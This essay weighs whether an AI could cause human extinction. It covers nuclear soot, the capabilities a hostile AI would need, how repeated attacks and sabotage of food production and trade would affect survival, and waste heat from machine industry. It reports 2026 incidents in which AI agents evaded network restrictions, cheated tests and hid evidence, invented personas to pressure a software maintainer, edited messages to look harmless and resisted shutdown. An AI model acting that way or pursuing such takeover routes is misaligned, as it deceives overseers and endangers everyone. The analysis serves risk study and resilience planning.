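The nine nuclear-armed countries together have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer argues in Scientific American that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions would not hit everyone, because people are too numerous and scattered, and there would be too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Bombing the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

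Plants would stop growing with far less soot than the asteroid produced. Scaling up the worst-case war in the climate models in proportion to the number of warheads gives about 410 Tg of soot for 12,000 warheads. That is less than 3% of the asteroid's total, but close to the roughly 430 Tg at which photosynthesis in the sea would largely stop.

The actual darkness would probably be milder, because the first few thousand warheads would already have burned many of the most crowded districts, leaving less fuel for the rest. The darkness would also end, which is a better reason to expect survivors. A group with a large grain store would have to last only until crops could grow again, and an AI that had used every warhead would have to build more to renew the soot.

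A country could build more weapons, and so could an AI that controlled a country's industry. According to The Debrief, Geist, another RAND researcher, thinks today's weapons probably could not cause human extinction but that a country could build an arsenal that plausibly might. Vermeer's argument therefore depends on the size of present stockpiles, and it would be much less reassuring if something hostile had run the weapons factories for decades.

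### What an AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues list four capabilities, and they think an AI's attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- an aim of causing human extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it.

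The last item separates extinction from a very large famine. Even after society had started to collapse, the AI would have to take further action against the survivors. The researchers expect that by then the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly have shut down. An AI that attacked too early would therefore lose its power supply and be unable to act against the people who were left.

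An AI would also depend on people at first, so it would have to learn to manage without them by the time they died out. The longer it waited to become independent, the longer it would have to stay hidden or trusted.

An AI might try to kill everyone because it regards people as a danger, even if it does not value extinction for its own sake. But that motive weakens as the danger shrinks, and a few thousand farmers on remote islands are no threat to a machine civilisation. The AI would have reason to hunt down these survivors only if it worried that their descendants might one day rebuild, or if the search took so few resources that even a tiny risk justified it.

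### An AI with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that RAND judged each method by whether it could kill everyone directly, although those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. In 1940, the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI might gain control by killing a similarly small share of people, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. In the comments below the post, it adds that the AI would have billions of years.

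The Dutch example shows that control can require few resources, but it is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. People surrender because they expect most of their own side to live, and they would have nothing to gain by surrendering to a victor they expected to kill everyone. The comparison therefore applies only to an AI that hid its intentions, or that took control first and decided to get rid of people later.

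The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would stick to three methods. A commenter replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, so critics should begin by naming a strategy that would work. The commenter added that losing control to an AI wouldn't make it easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. The Observatory answered that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, and that past genocides needed little technology.

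The commenter's demand can't settle the matter, because RAND's failure to find a reliable method is weak evidence about what a much more capable AI might find. But the demand is reasonable, because if critics never have to describe a route, no evidence could count against them. The Observatory comes close to conceding this when it calls its own scenarios speculative and says that calculation could do little to prove or disprove them.

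Past genocides have also left survivors, because some people fled or hid until the killers lost power. Hiding would help much less against an AI that never lost power. This suggests that an AI could cause extinction through hunger without a new weapon, by stopping food production in one region after another and returning wherever it started again. The AI would have to do this on every inhabited continent and along every coast, for as long as anyone was left.

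### One shock and many

Repetition can turn a survivable disaster into an unsurvivable one quickly. If each round left 1% of people alive, the number of survivors after *n* rounds would be

8 billion × 0.01^*n*,

which is 80 million after one round, 800,000 after two and 8,000 after three. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so three rounds would bring humanity close to the limit. A fourth would leave 80 people.

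This assumes that every round kills the same share of whoever remains. But survivors of the first round would be the hardest people to reach, and whatever protected them would often protect them again. Suppose 8 million people, one in a thousand, live in places so remote or well supplied that each round kills only half of them, while everyone else still faces a 99% death rate.

| After round | Survivors in easily reached places | Survivors in remote places | Total | Share who survived that round |
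|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 million | 4 million | 84 million | 1% |
| 2 | 800,000 | 2 million | 2.8 million | 3% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1 million | about 1 million | 36% |
| 10 | none | 7,800 | 7,800 | 50% |

The first round kills almost the same number of people as in the simple calculation, so the early death toll wouldn't show which calculation was right. By the third round, there are more than a hundred times as many survivors as in the simple calculation, and it takes ten rounds instead of three to reduce the population to 8,000.

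An opponent that learned from each round would kill more people than this. It could find out where people had survived and why, and its later attacks would hit people who had already eaten their reserves. If the death rate in remote places were 90% instead of 50%, about 16,000 people would be alive after three rounds and fewer than 1,000 after four. There are no data for choosing between 50% and 90%, because no past disaster involved an opponent that searched for the survivors.

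Repeated attacks would also have to come close enough together. A population that grows by 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, so attacks that each killed half of it would not reduce it in the long run if they came more than 70 years apart. An AI in lasting control may have no deadline, as the Observatory argues, but it would still have to strike again before people recovered, or stay and prevent the recovery.

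Preventing a recovery is a contest between damage and repair. Suppose that people restore a share *r* of their ruined food production each month, and the opponent ruins a share *d* of whatever is working. If both rates stay the same, the share in working order settles at

*r* / (*r* + *d*).

If the AI disables 10% of working food production each month and people repair 10% of what is broken, half of food production keeps working. To hold it down to 1%, the AI's damage rate would have to be 99 times the repair rate. A field or factory would then take ten months to restore, on average, and work for about three days before the AI disabled it again. Even then, the remaining 1% could feed 80 million people.

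Repairs would slow as people lost tools, seed and skilled workers. If repairs took ten times as long, the AI could hold production at 1% even if each restored site lasted about a month. That would still take a large, constant effort worldwide, which is hard to imagine from an AI without its own industry.

### What resilience research takes for granted

The findings of research on surviving a food catastrophe depend, to very different degrees, on nobody trying to make it worse.

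| Finding | What it relies on | Against an opponent that keeps interfering |
|---|---|---|
| Stored grain could feed a small share of humanity for years | Survivors keep the grain | Weaker for big stores than for many small ones |
| Factories could make food without farms | Fuel, power and spare parts keep arriving | Much weaker, since factories are large and easy to find |
| Moving crops could roughly double the worst harvests | Seed and knowledge cross borders | Weaker if countries stop cooperating |
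| Maize harvests recover within about 12 years of a nuclear war | The cause ends | Fails if the opponent renews the cause |
| Farmers who use little fuel or fertiliser lose least when industry fails | Nobody attacks their fields | Holds until the opponent turns to the farms themselves |
| Scattered groups are unlikely all to die out | Their fates are largely separate | Much weaker, since one opponent could threaten them all |

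An attack on cooperation alone could do enormous harm. In the model by Rivers and colleagues, ending trade in the worst nuclear winter scenario would leave about 2.5 billion people without enough to eat, even if resilient foods were produced and farms and factories suffered no further damage.

An AI might not have to do much to end that trade. Governments already ban food exports when they are frightened, even when the world has plenty of food, and a government that could not tell who was attacking it might blame a neighbour. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a central need was to work out who was responsible. The attack was scripted, so the exercise shows how people might respond but is not evidence that an AI could carry out such an attack.

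These losses would leave billions of people alive, and the last people an opponent would have to kill are those who depend least on trade and industry. The table's rows on recovery and scattered groups are more worrying, because these are the main reasons to expect that someone would survive if everything else failed. An opponent could remove both reasons, but only by staying active for years and reaching places with no industry to sabotage.

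Planners who took such an opponent seriously would prepare differently. Many small grain stores cost more to run than a few large ones, but they are harder to destroy. Locally saved seed is also harder to destroy than a central seed bank, and hand tools are harder to destroy than a factory. These measures would also help after a natural disaster that cut off transport.

### Where AI systems stood in late 2026

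AI systems in late 2026 are far from having all four capabilities. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Axios adds that AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But the report predates a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, did some of these things on a small scale.

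The most closely studied incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an expert group set up by the United Nations.

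No documented incident involves an AI that aimed to cause extinction. The OpenAI agents did pursue a goal nobody had given them, but that goal was to cheat on a test and hide the evidence, according to passages of the brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. When Anthropic investigated incidents involving its own models, it similarly found that they tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. This behavior is much closer to indifference than to malice, and it is far from a settled plan that could last for years.

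Experts disagree about how much the incidents reveal about AI itself. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) accuses the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI of treating a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about the model. The panel partly agrees. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) names neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but considers the way training can give agents goals of their own a more serious concern. Better security would have stopped these agents, but it might not stop agents that understood it and planned around it.

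There is more evidence about persuasion and concealment. In July 2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models internet access and a hacking challenge, with some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. Another agent left instructions online that later agents found and used.

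The deception failed when the maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The activity went on from 25 to 28 July before a security alert exposed it, and AISI then shut everything down within an hour. AISI cautions that its test design partly enabled the behaviour, and that it can't yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. An attempt at extinction would have to fool many more people for much longer, including some whose job is to look for it. Still, AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, where it depended on people being alert.

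There is much less evidence that an AI could control physical systems, since the agents in these incidents acted only through computers. That doesn't guarantee safety, because power grids, ports and factories also run on computers. As robots become more common, a hostile AI could also take over existing machines. Researchers at RAND warn that a software update may one day be enough to put millions of robots under such an AI's control, though they think existing security practices could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly.

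Resisting shutdown matters for any attack that has to last. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the United Nations panel's first report, in July 2026, found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In a later brief, the panel gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is, but points out that people's success in stopping the OpenAI agents doesn't show they could stop more capable ones.

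No AI can yet keep running without people to maintain its chips and power stations. An AI that somehow caused a worldwide famine in 2026 would probably stop running when its power failed, and the disaster would then end with some people still alive.

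## Could machine industry end farming as a side effect?

An AI with its own factories and power stations could end farming as a side effect of building more of them. Their heat alone would ruin most of today's farmland if they used several hundred times as much energy as people do now. That is about nine doublings of current energy use, and some researchers think an automated economy could double every year or faster.

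### The heat sum

Almost all the energy that machines use eventually turns into heat. The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more when it is warmer, so extra heat warms the planet until it loses energy as fast as it gains it. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) uses simple models of this kind to study planets whose inhabitants keep using exponentially more energy. Rising temperatures first harm living things and eventually leave the planet without liquid water.

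For the Earth, the starting figures in terawatts (TW, or trillions of watts) are:

- sunlight reaching the Earth: 1,361 watts per m² × 127.5 million km² ≈ 174,000 TW
- sunlight absorbed, since 30% reflects away: about 122,000 TW
- energy people use: about 20 TW, or 0.016% of the absorbed sunlight

The energy a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin (−18°C), so *H* terawatts of waste heat would warm it by about

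255 × [(1 + *H*/122,000)^(1/4) − 1] °C.

| Waste heat | Share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings of present energy use | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0.016% | 0 | 0.01°C |
| 1,220 TW | 1% | 6 | 0.6°C |
| 12,200 TW | 10% | 9.3 | 6°C |
| 24,400 TW | 20% | 10.3 | 12°C |
| 61,000 TW | 50% | 11.6 | 27°C |

The formula assumes that the heat spreads evenly and that the ground warms as much as the planet appears to from space. It also leaves out feedbacks, which matter much more. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps a little under 4 watts per square metre. The formula gives about 1°C of warming for that, but climate scientists' best estimate is 3°C. If feedbacks also tripled the warming from waste heat, 12,200 TW would warm the world by about 18°C. Nobody knows whether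 that ratio holds for such a large change, but 6°C is best read as a low estimate.

The oceans would delay the warming by years rather than centuries. If all of the extra 12,200 TW went into the top 100 metres of the sea, the water would warm by about 2.5°C in the first year. People would run out of food long before the oceans boiled away, which some writers mention as a possible result of AI industry. Boiling them away would take more than 9,000 years at 12,200 TW, even if no heat escaped.

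### How much warming crops could take

Zhao and colleagues estimated in 2017 that each degree Celsius of global warming cuts world yields by 7.4% for maize, 6.0% for wheat and 3.2% for rice if farmers don't adapt. Compounded over six degrees of warming, the losses would be about 37%, 31% and 18%. The true losses would probably be larger, because maize and rice set little grain if temperatures are much above 35°C while they flower.

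The heat would also make outdoor work deadly. Sherwood and Huber calculated in 2010 that after about 7°C of warming, some places would at times be too hot and humid for anyone to survive outdoors, even resting in the shade. At 11–12°C, these conditions would reach the places where most people now live.

That would be a catastrophe for billions of people, but some farmland would remain. Northern Canada and Siberia would stay farmable for longer, as would highlands, because air cools by about 6.5°C per kilometre of height. About 50 million years ago, the world was more than 10°C warmer than before industry, and forests grew near the poles. Crop models don't cover warming much beyond that. A rough guess is that outdoor crops would fail everywhere at around 25–30°C of warming.

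Going from 6°C of warming to 27°C takes only a little over two doublings of energy use, with or without feedbacks. So if industry kept doubling its energy use, the period in which people could survive by moving towards the poles would be short either way, unless something stopped the growth at the right level.

Fossil fuels could do as much damage through their carbon dioxide. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, by the researcher Damon Binder, lists at least 7.5 trillion tonnes of carbon in the world's coal, oil and gas. If machines started at today's rate of burning and doubled it every year, they would use all of it in about nine years. That would warm the world by about 12°C, using the usual rule of thumb of 1.65°C per trillion tonnes. Binder expects climate damage to limit the use of these fuels before they run out, but an AI indifferent to people might not care about the climate.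 Much of the warming would last for thousands of years after the burning stopped.

### Land and water

Solar panels on the ground add little extra heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates that covering all the world's land with thin solar film would supply about 6,000 TW. That is about half of the 12,200 TW in the heat calculation, so an AI that relied on such panels would run out of land before waste heat became the main problem.

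Cropland covers about a tenth of the land. If energy use doubled every year and the AI left all the cropland uncovered, it would run out of land to cover about two months sooner. The crops might still fail, because covering every forest and grassland around them would change the winds and rain.

Competition for fresh water could begin earlier. Machines cooled by evaporation use about 13 cubic kilometres of water a year for each terawatt of heat. At 220 TW, eleven times the world's present energy use, they would take as much fresh water as all farms now withdraw. This competition is a serious danger to farming in dry regions, but it would only weakly limit the machines, because seawater or air could cool many of them instead.

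### Taking the sunlight

Collectors in space could intercept sunlight before it reached the Earth. In the worst nuclear winter that Coupe and colleagues simulated, the ground received 30–40% of its normal light and the world cooled by 9–10°C. Collectors would have to take 60–70% of the Earth's sunlight to match that darkness, but much less to match the cold. By the same formula, losing 14% of sunlight cools the planet by about 9.5°C before feedbacks, and if feedbacks triple the effect, losing 5% is enough.

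For the same loss of sunlight, collectors in space cool the Earth more than soot does. Soot absorbs the Sun's energy high in the atmosphere, where some of it still warms the planet, while a collector in space stops the energy from reaching the Earth.

| Share of sunlight taken | Likely result for crops |
|---|---|
| 5–14% | As cold as the worst simulated nuclear winter, though still bright |
| 60–70% | As dark as that winter, and far colder |
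| About 80% | Close to the dimmest light in which staple crops have ripened in a trial, if something else kept them warm |
| 99% | Photosynthesis largely stops |

The 80% figure comes from the growth-chamber trial by Blouin and colleagues, which gave the crops about a tenth of full midday sun. Daylight averages roughly half its midday strength, so the crops got about a fifth of a normal day's light. Cold would therefore end outdoor farming long before lack of light did, unless waste heat replaced the lost warmth. An AI might shade the planet to keep its machines cool. If it blocked half of the sunlight the planet absorbs and its machines released the same amount of heat, the temperature would stay about the same, but crops would get half as much light.

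Shading is likely to come much later than overheating. An AI that wanted power would have no particular reason to put its collectors between the Earth and the Sun, since sunlight is just as strong everywhere else at the same distance from the Sun. If it spread them evenly around the Sun, the Earth would lose 5% of its light only when the collectors were taking 5% of the Sun's whole output. That is about 19 trillion TW, or present energy use doubled 40 times.

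A nearly complete shell of collectors could instead heat the Earth, while leaving plants almost no light they could use. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It points out that the collectors would give off infrared radiation, which could cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. The shell would eventually have to release as much energy as the Sun does. The Earth reflects 30% of sunlight but very little infrared, so it could absorb about 40% more energy than it does now.

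### How fast an automated economy could grow

Present AI is far below these limits. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data centre had 946 megawatts of computing power in September 2026. Producing 12,200 TW of heat would take almost 13 million data centres of that size.

How long this would take depends on how fast machines could build more machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI and robots can do all physical and mental work. Growth is slow today partly because new factories need workers, who can't be manufactured. Binder takes the US government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from each other, adds the cost of robots and computers, and calculates how quickly the system could copy itself.

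With no new technology, the machine economy would double in about a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. If half of the output went to people, the economy would double every 20 months. If it stopped using fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, which explains the method in more detail, finds that making robots and computing ten times as expensive has only a moderate effect. Poorer ores also make little difference, though oil would largely run out by the time the economy had grown fourfold.

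Better technology could speed this up. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* describes a solar power system designed to be copied quickly, using plastic film that lasts a year instead of panels that last 25. The system, including batteries, power lines and the factories that make them, could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on some technology that nobody yet produces at scale, and it covers only energy. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, which could slow the growth of the rest of industry.

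In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher, also expects doubling times of months. He notes that duckweed copies itself in a couple of days, so physics allows fast growth. But duckweed doesn't have to make microchips, so the comparison is weak evidence of how soon engineers could achieve such growth.

| Time for energy use to double | Time from 20 TW to 12,200 TW |
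|---|---|
| 35 years, or 2% growth a year | about 325 years |
| 2 years | 18–19 years |
| 1 year | 9 years |
| 1 month | 9 months |

The first doublings would be slower because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take four years to double, then two years to double again. If all energy use followed that path and then doubled yearly, it would reach 12,200 TW in about 13 years.

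### Reasons to doubt the growth estimates

Economists agree more about what full automation would do than about whether it will happen. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the theory and finds that machines able to copy themselves would raise growth dramatically. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that much less automation might be enough. In its simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years.

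Jones and Tonetti get a very different result by giving more weight to "weak links", the tasks that machines still can't do well. Output then depends on the slowest task, however fast the others become. They calculate that the speed-up would make output only 4% higher by 2040 than without it, and only 19% higher by 2060. They call the numbers very preliminary and used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation spreads.

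Binder answers the weak-link objection by arguing that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move to it from the other 19, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Twentyfold growth is only a little over four doublings, less than half the number required in the heat calculation. For the rest, Binder relies on machines learning the last tasks in the meantime, which is plausible but is the point in dispute.

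One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* suspects that the most advanced chip factories would also hold growth back, though perhaps only after several doublings. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, but admits to not having studied the question in detail. Another commenter asks who would buy all the goods. That is a good objection while people control the economy, but an AI building for its own purposes wouldn't need customers.

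Vasco Grilo, who reposted the podcast interview with Binder *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables roughly estimate how fast growth would be once machines can do everything, but contain no evidence about when or whether machines will be able to.

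### Why this would be harder to survive than a nuclear winter

Damage from machine industry could last longer than damage from soot, which falls out of the air within about ten years, or from a failed power grid, which people can repair. Conditions would get worse every year as industry grew, and they would stay bad for as long as the machines kept running. If harvests never recovered, stored grain would only delay starvation.

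Plans made for a nuclear winter could move crops in the wrong direction. They shift farming towards the tropics, but if machines overheated the planet, the coolest land would be near the poles and on high ground. If machines shaded the planet instead, the tropics would again be the better place to farm. If industry first heated the planet and later shaded it, survivors might have to move twice, across land that the machines were also using.

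People could in principle still make food without farming, since bacteria in a cooled tank don't depend on the weather. But the gas, electricity, steel and chillers needed for this would belong to the system that had displaced the farms. People could keep a food factory running only if the AI let them have supplies, or if they kept some industry of their own that the AI had no use for.

Isolation, which protects people from famine and war, would also help less. A remote island shares its air and sunlight with the rest of the world, so the warming that ended farming on the continents would reach gardens there too, even if no one searched for the inhabitants.

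### What might stop it

Machines also need cooling, which gives an AI a reason to limit the heat. This is weak protection for farms, because chips and motors can work at temperatures that kill wheat. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the Earth might sustain energy use equal to 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches it. If all of that were extra heat, it would warm the planet by about 4–9°C before counting climate feedbacks. Machines might still work after that much warming, but many farmers could not keep growing food.

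Moving industry into space would be a better solution. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times the Earth's solar energy and room to lose heat. Computers don't need to be on the ground, so he expects industry to move off the planet as it approaches the Earth's limits. Farming would survive that stage if the move came early enough, say after five or six doublings instead of nine or ten, though the later danger of shading would remain.

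An AI might also prefer not to grow quickly. But Greenblatt points out in notes for Redwood Research that with several AIs in power, rapid growth could still happen if just one of them wanted it, unless the others stopped that AI or reached an agreement with it.

People can prevent all of this while they still hold power. Nobody could hide a hundredfold increase in power stations, and governments already decide where companies may build them. Binder doubts that any ban would last, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and better armed than one that didn't. Shulman thinks the great powers might agree to slow growth, perhaps to a doubling every year instead of every month, but he doubts they would slow it much further.

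People would have to act before the damage looked severe. When waste heat reached 2.5% of absorbed sunlight, it would have warmed the world by only about 1.6°C, not counting feedbacks. If it doubled every year, people would then have two years to stop the growth before it reached 10%, and the machines might already supply most of the electricity, goods and weapons they relied on.
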